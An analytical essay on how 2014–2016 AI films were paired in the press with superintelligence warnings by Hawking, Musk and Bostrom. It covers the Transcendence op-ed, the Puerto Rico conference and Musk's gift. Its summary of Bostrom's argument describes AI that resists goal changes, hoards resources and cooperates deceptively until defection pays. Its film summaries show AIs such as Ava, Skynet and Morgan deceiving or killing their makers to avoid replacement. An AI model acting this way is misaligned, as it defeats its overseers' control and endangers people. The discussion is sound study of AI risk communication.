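# Press Coverage That Linked the AI Films of 2014–2016 to Warnings by Hawking, Musk and Bostrom

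## The films, the three warners and the idea of a news peg

Between 2014 and 2016 film studios released an unusual number of films about artificial intelligence (AI) and artificial beings: *Transcendence*, *Ex Machina*, *Chappie*, *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, *Terminator Genisys* and *Morgan*. In the same years the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom warned publicly that machines cleverer than people might end human history. Newspapers, magazines and websites often covered the films and the warnings in one article. A feature on a robot film would quote Hawking, or mention Musk's fear of superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every field. This coverage may have brought an obscure academic worry to a mass audience, but it may also have led readers to treat that worry as science fiction.

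People noticed the run of films while it was happening. A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, counted five films and a television series about robots or AI in just under nine months, from Disney's *Big Hero 6* in November 2014 to *Terminator Genisys* in July 2015. The writer could not recall so many prominent ones in so short a time, but doubted that such stories work as warnings, arguing that fiction can "soften up" the public and that even a dark film may excite people more than it alarms them.

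### Why editors want a peg

A news peg is a current event, such as a film release, that gives an editor a reason to run a story now. Ben Welsh, in *What You Need Is a News Peg*, a guide he wrote as a Los Angeles Times journalist, describes it as something "out there in the world" that people already care about. His examples include an election day, the Oscars and the hatching of a billion cicadas. A reporter's own deadline does not count, because nobody outside the newsroom is waiting for it. Welsh argues that pegged work finds more readers and that a peg with a known date lets a newsroom prepare. For example, he had written most of the code for a map of Los Angeles election results weeks before the city finished counting the votes.

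Editors also expect a news peg from outside contributors. *What Editors Look For*, by staff at the Annenberg School for Communication, tells academics that editors ask "Why now?" of any pitch, and that a daily paper may consider an event stale after a couple of days. It also suggests keeping a piece written and ready for the next time its theme returns to the headlines.

AI risk fits this system badly. No one knows when the feared event would happen, and it has no anniversary. The Open Notebook's *Why Now?* (2026), a guide for science journalists, describes how reporters on such timeless subjects may hold an idea for a year or two until something revives it, such as a new book or documentary on the topic. The link can be loose. The approach of Halloween encouraged one reporter to pitch a story on bat research, which ran in November and did not mention the holiday. A journalism professor in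 the guide warns against forcing a connection that feels unnatural.

A big film is close to an ideal news peg, since the studio announces the date months ahead and supplies the pictures, the stars and the interviews. A Big Think column on climate films argues that they increase news coverage beyond what events in science or policy would produce, and introduce interpretations that the coverage might otherwise have lacked. The columnist searched the headlines and opening paragraphs of eight American newspapers for Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* and compared the result with an earlier study's figures. The documentary had already drawn substantially more attention than a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, though less than the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*. These article counts don't show what readers took away. Climate change also had its own reporters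 by then, unlike AI risk, so the parallel is suggestive at most.

### The timeline

The table sets the film openings beside the warnings and the main publications by or about Bostrom.

| Date | Film opening | Warning or related event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2014 | *Transcendence* (US) | |
| April–May 2014 | | Op-ed by Hawking and three other scientists, pegged to *Transcendence* |
| July 2014 | | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears in Britain |
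| 3 August 2014 | | Musk's two tweets |
| 1 September 2014 | | *Superintelligence* appears in the US |
| 24 October 2014 | | Musk's remarks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
| 2 December 2014 | | The BBC broadcasts its Hawking interview |
| January 2015 | | Musk gives $10 million for research on AI safety |
| 21 January 2015 | *Ex Machina* (UK) | |
| 6 March 2015 | *Chappie* (US) | |
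| 10 April 2015 | *Ex Machina* (US) | |
| 27 April 2015 | | TED releases Bostrom's talk |
| 1 May 2015 | *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (US) | |
| 1 July 2015 | *Terminator Genisys* (US) | |
| 23 November 2015 | | The New Yorker profiles Bostrom |
| July 2016 | | The Financial Times interviews Bostrom |
| 2 September 2016 | *Morgan* (US) | |

Musk's tweets, his MIT remarks and Hawking's BBC interview all came in the nine months between *Transcendence* and *Ex Machina*. Only the spring 2014 op-ed was pegged to a film. When four AI films opened between January and July 2015, journalists already had striking quotations from famous men, and the releases provided a news peg.

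### What Musk and Hawking said

Musk was recommending a book, not replying to anyone, in his tweets of August 2014. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced two of them. One called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* worth reading and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In the other, Musk hoped that humans are not merely "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" (a boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main one), but called that outcome "increasingly probable".

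Musk made the October remark at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* includes a transcript. An audience member asked whether Musk planned to enter the field of AI, what he thought of it and how close it was to being ready. Musk replied that people should be very careful, that AI was "probably" the biggest existential threat if he "had to guess", and that he increasingly favoured some regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international. He then said, in a line that was widely quoted, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He compared AI developers to the man in the story who has the pentagram and the holy water and is sure he can control the demon. When the questioner asked whether this ruled out sending HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: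 A Space Odyssey*, to Mars, Musk answered that real AI would make HAL look like a puppy.

Press coverage dropped Musk's hedges almost at once. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, described Musk as warning "in no uncertain terms". Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) opened with the claim that he calls AI humanity's biggest existential threat, then quoted his full statement, which he had framed as a guess.

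Musk had no research record in AI. He ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he had invested in Vicarious, a start-up that aimed at human-level vision, language and motor control, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk*. He therefore knew some of the people building the technology. But his warnings drew coverage mainly because he was famous. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*, the reporter conceded that readers might easily dismiss such comments as an overindulgence in science fiction, and gave Musk's prominence as the reason to reconsider. Users had retweeted and favourited the tweet thousands of times.

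Hawking spoke about AI in December 2014 because an interviewer asked about his speech equipment. He had motor neurone disease and was using a new communication system from Intel, with software from the British company SwiftKey that learned his habits and suggested his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful, but that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He argued that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

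Hawking was a leading theoretical physicist who used AI but had done no work in the field. The BBC contrasted his view with that of Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time". No film came up in the quoted exchange, but the news agency AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) likened his scenario to the *Terminator* films in its second sentence.

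### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom had the longest record on the subject. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), the New Yorker profile, traces his first paper on artificial superintelligence to the 1990s and his concept of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, to 2002. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He had trained in analytic philosophy, with some theoretical physics, and did not build AI systems. Many prominent researchers who did build them considered his basic views implausible or a distraction.

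*Superintelligence* expands on an argument Bostrom had made two years earlier in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The paper defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Intelligence in this sense does not determine a mind's goals, and Bostrom concludes that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, after the right angle between two axes on a graph. A brilliant machine could care only about calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on one beach. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, with minor exceptions (a very dim system might lack the memory for complicated motives). Bostrom adds that such simple goals would be easier to build in than a human set of values.

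Very different goals nevertheless favour the same means, which he calls instrumental convergence. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi will compute more of them if it still exists next year, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. It also has reason to improve its own thinking, develop better technology, gather resources and prevent anyone from changing its goal. Even a machine with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32, unless it had something better to do or checking had a downside for it.

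Danger arises when a system competently pursues a misspecified goal, one that differs from what its makers wanted. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, compares the machine to a genie that does what people asked and not what they wish they had asked. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, his review of Bostrom's book (Brundage, 2015), repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI instructed to keep humans safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Good behaviour doesn't show that a machine is safe, because a machine built to compute digits of pi might cooperate with people while that yields the most digits and stop once it expects more without them.

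None of this requires malice or consciousness. The AI harms humans because they are in its way, could interfere with it, or are made of matter it can use. The 2012 paper never explicitly claims that consciousness is unnecessary, but its definition of intelligence doesn't include inner experience, and Bostrom allows for systems so alien that they have no clear counterpart to human beliefs and desires.

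How much damage such a machine could do depends on its power, and here the book relies on a further premise that critics attacked. Bostrom writes the growth of a machine's intelligence as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard further improvement is. Once the system does most of the work on itself, optimisation power grows along with its abilities, and progress may become very fast. This is close to what Hawking told the BBC. Brundage reports three doubts about this idea. The economist Robin Hanson held that innovation comes from many places at once, so one project could hardly outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending on a technology strongly drives its rate of progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading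 AI scientist, suspected that growing complexity might limit progress in a way that more computing power could not overcome. All three doubts concern the speed of progress and the chance of a single machine taking over. They don't affect the reasoning about goals, which Brundage thinks is useful even if no machine ever races ahead.

Bostrom did not say any of this would happen soon, and he did not oppose the technology. In the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016), he told the interviewer that it would be "a tragedy" if people never developed superintelligence. He also disliked the association with science fiction that the films brought. He told Khatchadourian that he had never been keen on stories built on "wow" ideas, and that cranks, popular media and science fiction had traditionally occupied his subject and scared serious academics away.

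Musk and Hawking each stated only part of this argument. Hawking said that AI could improve itself rapidly and that humans, limited by slow evolution, couldn't compete, but he didn't mention the AI's goals. Musk's comparison of AI to a demon captures people's misplaced confidence that they can control it, which is close to the central point. But it also implies that AI would have evil intentions, which the argument doesn't require.

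### The machines in the films

Bostrom warns in his paper against attributing human drives to machines. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk: old pulp magazine covers showed insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as if the aliens shared the artists' attraction to women. This warning can be applied to the motives in the six films.

In *Transcendence*, anti-technology militants fatally wound an AI researcher, and his wife uploads his mind to a computer. The uploaded mind spreads across the internet and uses microscopic machines to heal people and link them to itself. It acts out of love, carrying out the wife's hope of repairing the world, and humans shut it down before they understand this.

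In *Ex Machina*, a young programmer visits the remote house of his employer, who has built a robot named Ava and wants him to judge whether she has a mind. Ava wants to escape before her maker replaces her, so she wins the programmer's sympathy, helps kill the employer and leaves the programmer locked inside.

In *Chappie*, an engineer gives a scrapped Johannesburg police robot consciousness, and a gang raises it like a child and draws it into a robbery. Chappie wants the affection of those who raised him, and he doesn't want to die when his failing battery runs out.

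In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, the inventor Tony Stark tries to create a peacekeeping AI, Ultron, which decides that humanity is the obstacle to peace and tries to drop a city on the Earth like an asteroid. Ultron is driven by a twisted reading of its assignment, contempt for people and a grudge against Stark.

In *Terminator Genisys*, a soldier travels back from a future war to help Sarah Connor and an ageing Terminator stop the launch of a new operating system. The system is a disguised version of Skynet, a military AI that sees humans as a threat to its existence and wants to exterminate them.

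In *Morgan*, a company sends a risk consultant to a secluded laboratory to decide what to do with an artificial being, grown from synthetic DNA, that has attacked one of its keepers. The being, Morgan, kills to stay alive and free, and out of anger at the people who confined it.

*Age of Ultron* comes nearest to showing a misspecified goal, but obscures it by making Ultron spiteful. Ava and Skynet protect themselves, as Bostrom would predict, but the films present them as wanting survival and freedom for their own sake, whereas his machine would want these to help it calculate digits of pi. *Morgan* has no computer mind. Audiences could easily conclude that the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious and resents its makers, a belief with no basis in Bostrom's argument.

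### Reach and fidelity

Reach and fidelity are separate tests of whether pairing the films with the warnings served the subject. Reach is how many people, and which ones, the coverage made aware of AI risk, and what they then did. Fidelity is how much of the researchers' argument the coverage kept.

A warning can reach many people without its argument reaching them. Musk's first tweet spread widely, and International Business Times UK told its readers that the book he was recommending "involves a robot uprising". Bostrom's 2012 paper in *Minds and Machines* contains the whole argument but had far fewer readers. An article can also quote Hawking accurately and still miss Bostrom's concern, because Hawking never mentioned goals.

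It is hard to tell how much the films helped the warnings reach a wider audience, because interest in AI was also rising for other reasons. Khatchadourian suggested that *Superintelligence* may have succeeded because the field had made striking advances and everyday technology had begun to look intelligent. The book became a New York Times best-seller in 2014, the year before *Ex Machina*, *Chappie* and *Age of Ultron* opened.

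## The Transcendence article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

Hawking, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek wrote one of the earliest articles to tie an AI film to a warning about AI. *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014) appeared on the Huffington Post, an American news site, around the weekend when *Transcendence* opened in the United States. The British newspaper The Independent ran a lightly edited version on 1 May. Tegmark and Wilczek were physicists at MIT, and Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong nuclear force. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was the only one of the four who worked on AI, and he had co-written the field's standard textbook. Because the scientists wrote the op-ed themselves, they, rather than a reporter, were responsible for whatever it left out.

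### The argument

The article opened with *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film with Johnny Depp and Morgan Freeman. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek expected it to tempt readers into dismissing highly intelligent machines "as mere science fiction", which they wrote could be "our worst mistake ever". They did not claim that the film was accurate, and they mentioned it again only once, to say that a real transition might unfold differently and to give the word that Depp's character uses for it. Readers could follow the article without having seen the film.

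As evidence that the subject was real, they listed self-driving cars, the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. They called these symptoms of an "IT arms race" and predicted that the coming decades would make them look small. The list shows that companies were spending heavily and getting results, but each system did a fairly narrow job, and the four didn't explain why more such systems should lead to a machine that outthinks people in general. Russell had explained the financial incentive more fully elsewhere. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), a set of notes that the charity evaluator GiveWell made seven weeks before the film opened, records that he thought a company or researcher could gain billions of dollars from a marginal improvement in AI algorithms. Market pressure for better AI would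 therefore probably grow as more industries used it.

The four then reasoned that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so magnifying that intelligence might help people end war, disease and poverty. They wrote that success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history", but that it might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks.

They then sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive. In the near term, armed forces were considering weapons that choose and kill their own targets, and the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had called for a treaty to ban them. In the medium term, the four expected AI to bring both wealth and upheaval to the economy, and cited Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book *The Second Machine Age*. Both were ordinary policy questions in 2014, and they may have made the third, more distant risk easier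 to accept, but they don't support it. A ban on autonomous weapons would not restrain a machine that was improving itself, and the loss of jobs doesn't make human extinction more likely. The four drew the distinction themselves, writing that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

Their long-term case starts from the claim that no physical law prevents particles from forming arrangements that compute better than those in human brains. They added an idea from Irving Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes. In a 1965 passage that Tegmark (2017) quotes in *Life 3.0*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better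 machines than people can. This would cause an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good also wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that the op-ed omits.

The point about physics is a reply to people who think superhuman machines are impossible, but it isn't evidence of when anyone might build one or how hard it would be. Good's final step also needs support, because progress would fade if each improvement made the next one much harder. Bengio's doubt about Bostrom's version is similar. The four avoided the problem by claiming only that an explosive transition is "possible".

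The four imagined a technology that could outsmart financial markets, invent faster than human researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people can't understand. They never explained why it would turn any of this against humanity, which is the article's biggest gap. The article doesn't include Bostrom's answer, that an AI's goal could be misspecified, and a reader with films in mind could easily assume malice.

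Russell knew that answer well. He had told GiveWell that nobody knew how to write a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) that an AI could follow without risking unacceptable decisions. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, did not obviously solve this, since someone still has to define when the machine earns a reward. He thought that Bostrom's paperclip argument applied to both methods. One or two sentences could have made that point, even in a six-paragraph piece. The omission matters for fidelity because no journalist had simplified the argument here.

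The four criticised complacency about AI by comparing its arrival to that of aliens. If a superior civilisation sent humanity a text message saying it would arrive in a few decades, they asked, would people reply that they would leave the lights on? They thought the world was treating AI more or less this way. The comparison makes a fair point that preparation can be urgent even when an event is decades away. But it assumes that the visitors are certain to come and have given a rough date, and AI researchers agreed on neither. Tegmark reports a poll at a January 2015 conference in which the median guess for human-level AI was 2055, while some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more. Rodney Brooks, a former MIT roboticist, told him he was 100% sure it would not happen in Tegmark's lifetime. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to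 worry about overpopulation on Mars.

Whether the alien or the Mars comparison fits better depends largely on how likely superhuman AI is and how long the safety work would take. The alien comparison also leaves out that people would build the machines themselves and could choose to build them differently or not at all. Tegmark later argued more simply, and with fewer assumptions, that a modest budget for safety research is justified if the risk isn't negligible, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down.

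The op-ed ended with a complaint that little serious research addressed these questions outside four small institutes: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute. Russell had told GiveWell much the same. He recalled that a panel of the main American AI association had studied the risks a few years earlier and mostly concluded that the technology was too distant to be a concern yet.

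The complaint was reasonable, but the signatories had a stake in it. *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, a notice of the op-ed from Cambridge's CSER, describes Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as advisers to the centre. Tegmark was also a founder of the Future of Life Institute. The author notes in The Independent list university posts, books and prizes, but not these ties. The four asked for nothing specific, such as a law, a donation or a research programme, and only urged everyone to consider what they could do to improve the odds.

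### The two versions

*Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014) kept its whole argument when it moved to The Independent. Apart from British spelling and minor grammatical edits, these are the main changes.

| Passage | Huffington Post, April 2014 | The Independent, 1 May 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| The film | "debuts this weekend" | "playing in cinemas" |
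| Dismissing the subject | "our worst mistake ever" | "our worst mistake in history" |
| What the aliens send | "a text message" | "a message" |
| The four institutes | "small non-profit institutes" | "non-profit institutes" |
| The Cambridge centre | "Cambridge Center for Existential Risk" | "Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk" |
| Who should act | "All of us", "not only scientists, industrialists and generals" | "All of us" |

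Someone updated the news peg, which was almost two weeks old by then, and corrected the name of the Cambridge centre. Removing "small" slightly weakened the complaint about neglect. The argument was otherwise the same in both versions.

The headlines differed much more. The Huffington Post's title punned on the film's name, named no one, and stated the subject, complacency about superintelligent machines. The Independent's headline began with "Stephen Hawking:" followed by a quotation in which he appears to say that *Transcendence* looks at the implications of AI and to ask whether we take AI seriously enough. The quoted words do not appear in the article. The caption on a photograph of Hawking gave just his name, and only the line beneath the headline credited "a group of leading scientists".

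Hawking's name also came first in both bylines, but this is little evidence of his role. The Independent listed the four alphabetically, while the Huffington Post had put Tegmark second and Russell third. The headline, however, presented the piece as Hawking's, and this had an effect. By 12 June the futurist Thomas Frey (2014) had written in *Artificial Intelligence will be Crashing the Stock Market in 3, 2, 1…* that Hawking had "opened the world's eyes" to the dangers of AI a few weeks earlier. Frey's opening mentions no co-authors and reduces the warning to the possibility that AI might outsmart people in financial markets.

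### Who started it

The best evidence comes from Tegmark, who tells the story twice in *Life 3.0*. On 15 March 2014 he and the other founders of the Future of Life Institute held a brainstorming session at his house with about thirty students, professors and other thinkers from the Boston area. They agreed that their first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. Wilczek suggested starting with an op-ed to draw attention to the issue. Tegmark then approached Hawking, whom he knew as a fellow physicist, and Russell, whom he had not yet met.

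By this account, Wilczek had the idea, Tegmark organised the work and Hawking agreed to join. Tegmark doesn't say who wrote the first draft and mentions only "many edits". At least one reader guessed that spring that Tegmark had started the op-ed and written it, because it resembled an earlier text of his. Parts of the op-ed were certainly not new. An earlier essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for a general audience, moves from Good in 1965 to the singularity, a term it credits to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. It then describes a technology "outsmarting all financial markets", out-inventing researchers and out-manipulating leaders. The op-ed makes the same points in the same order. It also appeared on Tegmark's Huffington Post blog, which is consistent with the guess but doesn't prove it.

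Hawking's part is harder to judge. His name did the most to sell the piece, but nothing in Tegmark's account suggests that Hawking wrote little or signed without much thought. The Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam* describes him as a long-time collaborator who sometimes answered emails faster than its writer's graduate students and was not afraid to warn about nuclear weapons and AI. His later statement to the BBC also matches the op-ed's passage on self-improving machines.

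Tegmark does not mention *Transcendence* as the occasion for the op-ed in either of his accounts, though in the short story that opens his book, some human characters recall that the AI in the film made its first millions on the stock market. In mid-March, five weeks before the film opened, the group decided to write an op-ed. The scientists first wanted to publish and then found a film to tie their argument to, as the guides for academics recommend. It is unknown who thought of using the film.

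The link to a current film was presumably meant to attract newspaper editors, but Tegmark writes that The New York Times and many other American newspapers rejected the op-ed, even though Hawking and a Nobel laureate had signed it. He then posted it on his own Huffington Post blog, which didn't require an editor's approval. Arianna Huffington, the site's founder, emailed him that she was "thrilled to have it" and put it at the top of the front page. Her message, as he quotes it, doesn't mention the film. She may have liked the timing, but Hawking's byline could have been enough.

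### How readers received it

Several blogs had already reposted the article by 22 April, and one blogger remarked that it was unusual to see Hawking co-author an opinion piece, especially one related to a blockbuster. Another reproduced the last two paragraphs under the title *We should take Skynet seriously*, although those paragraphs never mention Skynet or the *Terminator* films. The title linked the four scientists' warning to a more violent film, though they had asked readers to look past *Transcendence*.

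The first press reports also changed the argument. Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, in a trade magazine for engineers, named all four and kept their point about science fiction, but its first sentence replaced "success in creating AI" with a significant "augmentation of human intelligence" through AI. Augmentation leaves people in charge, whereas the op-ed's long-term worry was a machine that nobody controls. The writer admitted not having seen *Transcendence* and turned to a film critic, who connected it with the culture of technophobia behind the predatory computers of older films.

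People who already worried about AI risk were pleased but divided, to judge by their discussions online. Some were startled by Russell's signature and gave it far more weight than the three physicists'. Others regretted that the piece had appeared on a site full of celebrity gossip. One reader complained that it contained little argument and would not have persuaded anyone who wasn't already concerned. Another replied that six paragraphs for a general audience could hardly offer more than an appeal to authority. The article did have this weakness, since it gave readers who didn't trust its signatories little reason to worry beyond Good's intelligence explosion.

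The film gave Russell one clear opportunity when the American radio programme Science Friday invited him and the neuroscientist Christof Koch to discuss it for almost 27 minutes on 9 May. According to the summary of Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014), the segment covers what it would take to "upload" a mind and what "really worries" the two guests about strong AI, meaning AI with general human-like ability. The segment would not have existed without the film, so it is as direct a gain in reach as any in the case. But part of the time went to uploading, a plot device that the op-ed doesn't mention.

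The Conversation's *Business is waking up to the idea of deep learning* introduced Russell as the "real life equivalent" of Will Caster, Depp's character in *Transcendence*, a Berkeley researcher who is trying to build a sentient computer. Russell did work at Berkeley and warn about AI, but neither the op-ed nor the concerns he described to GiveWell involve sentience.

In *Film Review* (2014), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also used *Transcendence* to introduce questions about artificial minds and to argue that they matter for real decisions. The review appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in September, long after the film had stopped being news, and probably had few readers.

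The four had called *Transcendence* a blockbuster, but it took $103 million at the box office on a budget of $100–150 million, according to the encyclopedia entry *Transcendence (2014 film)*. Cinemas keep a share of ticket sales, so the film almost certainly lost money in theaters. The op-ed could draw on its advance publicity for a few weeks at most, and later writers such as Frey remembered Hawking.

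### The conference, the letter and the gift

In the first chapter of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark writes that the op-ed's place on the Huffington Post's front page "triggered a wave of media coverage of AI safety" for the rest of 2014, which Musk, Bill Gates and other technology leaders joined. He is more cautious in the epilogue, writing that it "helped ignite the public debate". He then describes the institute's growth, a conference in Puerto Rico, an open letter and a gift of $10 million from Musk. Tegmark witnessed most of these events, but he was also the institute's co-founder, writing three years later, and had reasons to see the op-ed, the institute's first project, as the start of the story.

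The op-ed cannot have prompted the founding of the Future of Life Institute, because Tegmark and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, had already begun planning a non-profit in January 2014. Within weeks they had recruited the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who offered up to $100,000 a year, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student. The op-ed came out of the March meeting and named the institute publicly about a month before its founders incorporated it on 23 May. They held a launch event in a packed MIT auditorium, where the actor Alan Alda questioned experts about the future of technology. Publicity from the op-ed may have helped to fill the seats, but Tegmark doesn't claim that it did.

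The wave of coverage is partly documented. The reposts, The Independent's version, the trade report and the radio segment all appeared within three weeks of the film's opening. The evidence for the op-ed's influence is weaker after that. Musk's tweets, his MIT remark and Hawking's BBC interview each had its own occasion, and neither man referred to the op-ed in the statements that spread. By 26 January 2015, WGBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) was reporting that pessimists about superintelligence were "in the news lately", but the open letter and Musk's gift were already public. The op-ed may have made editors more willing to print the later warnings, but nobody has shown that it caused them.

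Interest was also rising for a simpler reason. A University of Kentucky page summarizing an article about Russell attributes the new concern to breakthroughs in machine learning and vast improvements in computing power, which had brought a surge of research funding. Russell told GiveWell that recent progress had weakened the case for putting off the subject. On this view, progress in AI prompted both the op-ed and the coverage. That seems at least as plausible as Tegmark's version, though it doesn't explain why the warnings became front-page news in those particular months.

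Tegmark contacted Musk after Musk's August tweet about *Superintelligence*, and they spoke by phone a few weeks later. Musk agreed to join the institute's scientific advisory board, attend its conference, and possibly fund research. They met at MIT in October, after the symposium where Musk had spoken of summoning the demon.

Musk's funding was still in doubt on 27 December, when he told Tegmark by phone, "I don't think this is gonna work." He feared that a safety research programme would create a false sense of security and let reckless researchers express concern about the problem without acting on it. Tegmark argued that it would help to draw more AI researchers into the subject. After the call cut out, Musk emailed an offer of $5 million over three years, then wondered whether to make it $10 million.

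Tegmark's account doesn't connect Musk's concern with the op-ed. Musk cited Bostrom in public, and his stake in Vicarious gave him a separate source of knowledge. Tegmark doesn't record what Musk believed before April 2014, so it is unclear whether the op-ed changed his views, confirmed them or escaped his notice. The account does support the view that Bostrom's book prompted Musk's tweet, which led Tegmark to approach him. Musk's objection in December also suggests that he had thought about the problem himself.

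The conference took place in early January 2015 at a beach resort in Puerto Rico. Tegmark and his colleagues wanted leading AI researchers to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on concrete research. They called it "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", the least alarming title they could think of. Tallinn's generosity let them make it free, and they barred journalists, partly because of how the press had treated Musk's MIT remark. Participants discussed a list of research priorities that Russell and several young volunteers had helped prepare. Almost everyone signed an open letter proposing that the field aim for beneficial intelligence, not just more intelligence.

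Musk announced his gift there on 4 January without mentioning the amount. Tegmark asked everyone present to keep the news secret because SpaceX was about to launch a rocket and didn't want a distraction. Musk tweeted a link to the letter on 11 January and one to the news of the gift four days later. More than eight thousand people eventually signed the letter. About three hundred research teams applied for grants, asking for about $100 million in total, and a panel of AI professors and other researchers chose thirty-seven. The Open Philanthropy Project, a Californian charity, also contributed money.

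The letter, the gift and the grants are on the public record, and Musk endorsed the first two himself. The private calls and emails are known only from Tegmark's account, though he quotes them closely and includes details that reflect poorly on the plan. Neither the public record nor his account shows that the op-ed's readers had any part in the letter, the gift or the grants. These came from invitations, phone calls and one donor's decision, and the organisers kept the press away while they worked.

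Some of this might have happened without the op-ed. On 28 February 2014, before the institute's first meeting, Russell suggested to GiveWell that about a dozen researchers go on a retreat for a week or two to build a technical framework for studying AI risk, which could later attract government funding. He also recommended four other people to talk to. Three of them, Bostrom, Bart Selman of Cornell and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, sat on the superintelligence panel in Puerto Rico just before Musk's announcement. GiveWell was already investigating the subject, and the Open Philanthropy Project, which grew out of GiveWell, later added to Musk's gift.

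The op-ed's clearest contribution to the conference was to bring Tegmark and Russell together. Tegmark wanted an AI expert to sign it alongside Hawking and asked Russell, whom he had not met. They first met in a Paris café that June, two months after the op-ed appeared. Tegmark calls their partnership the most important step in organising the conference, because Russell's standing helped bring leaders of the field, including Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind, onto the organising committee.

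## How film features and reviews used the warnings

By the time the open letter and Musk's gift became public, film writers had a series of similar films to explain and alarming quotations to draw on. Many used the quotations to explain the films, though a surprising number didn't. Those who did often named the famous people behind the warnings but left out their reasons.

This section draws on twenty features, lists and essays from December 2014 to December 2015. Searching the web for each film's title together with "Hawking", "Musk", "Bostrom" or "warning" finds most of them, and searching for articles on the year's AI films finds the rest. The count excludes ordinary reviews and news items about Hawking, though they are also relevant. An article republished on several sites counts once.

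### Trend pieces that left the warnings out

Entertainment Weekly's *Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the (Movie) World* (2014) was a three-page trend piece in the magazine's issue of 26 December. A library abstract lists its subjects as the coming films, the popularity of science fiction in 2014 and the way films portray relationships between robots and humans, and does not mention the warnings. In Computational Complexity's *Computers Turn Good and Evil* (2015), a post on a computer science blog, the writer put the feature beside a Wired headline about AI worrying the world's brightest minds, and asked what the average person should think. The writer's answer was "Relax", because people still control the technology, but the warnings were that people could lose that control.

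Eight of the twenty articles don't name Hawking, Musk or Bostrom. Most of the eight are by entertainment writers, who looked to everyday life to explain the trend. ScreenCrush's *Rise of the Machines*, published as *Age of Ultron* opened, covered more than a dozen films released since 2013. Its writer thought they expressed worries about phones ruining attention spans, gadgets taking people's jobs and, for the studios, piracy and streaming. Den of Geek's *Ultron and the meaning of robots and AI in modern sci-fi movies* attributed the trend to distrust of technology companies, an explanation borrowed from Alex Garland, the director of *Ex Machina*. Garland gave O'Sullivan the same explanation in a Washington Post interview, *Our very real fascination with artificial intelligence*.

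These are reasonable readings, and a writer who thinks the films are about phones has no need to mention Hawking. But someone could have followed the year's AI films closely in the entertainment press without learning that anyone considered superintelligence a real danger.

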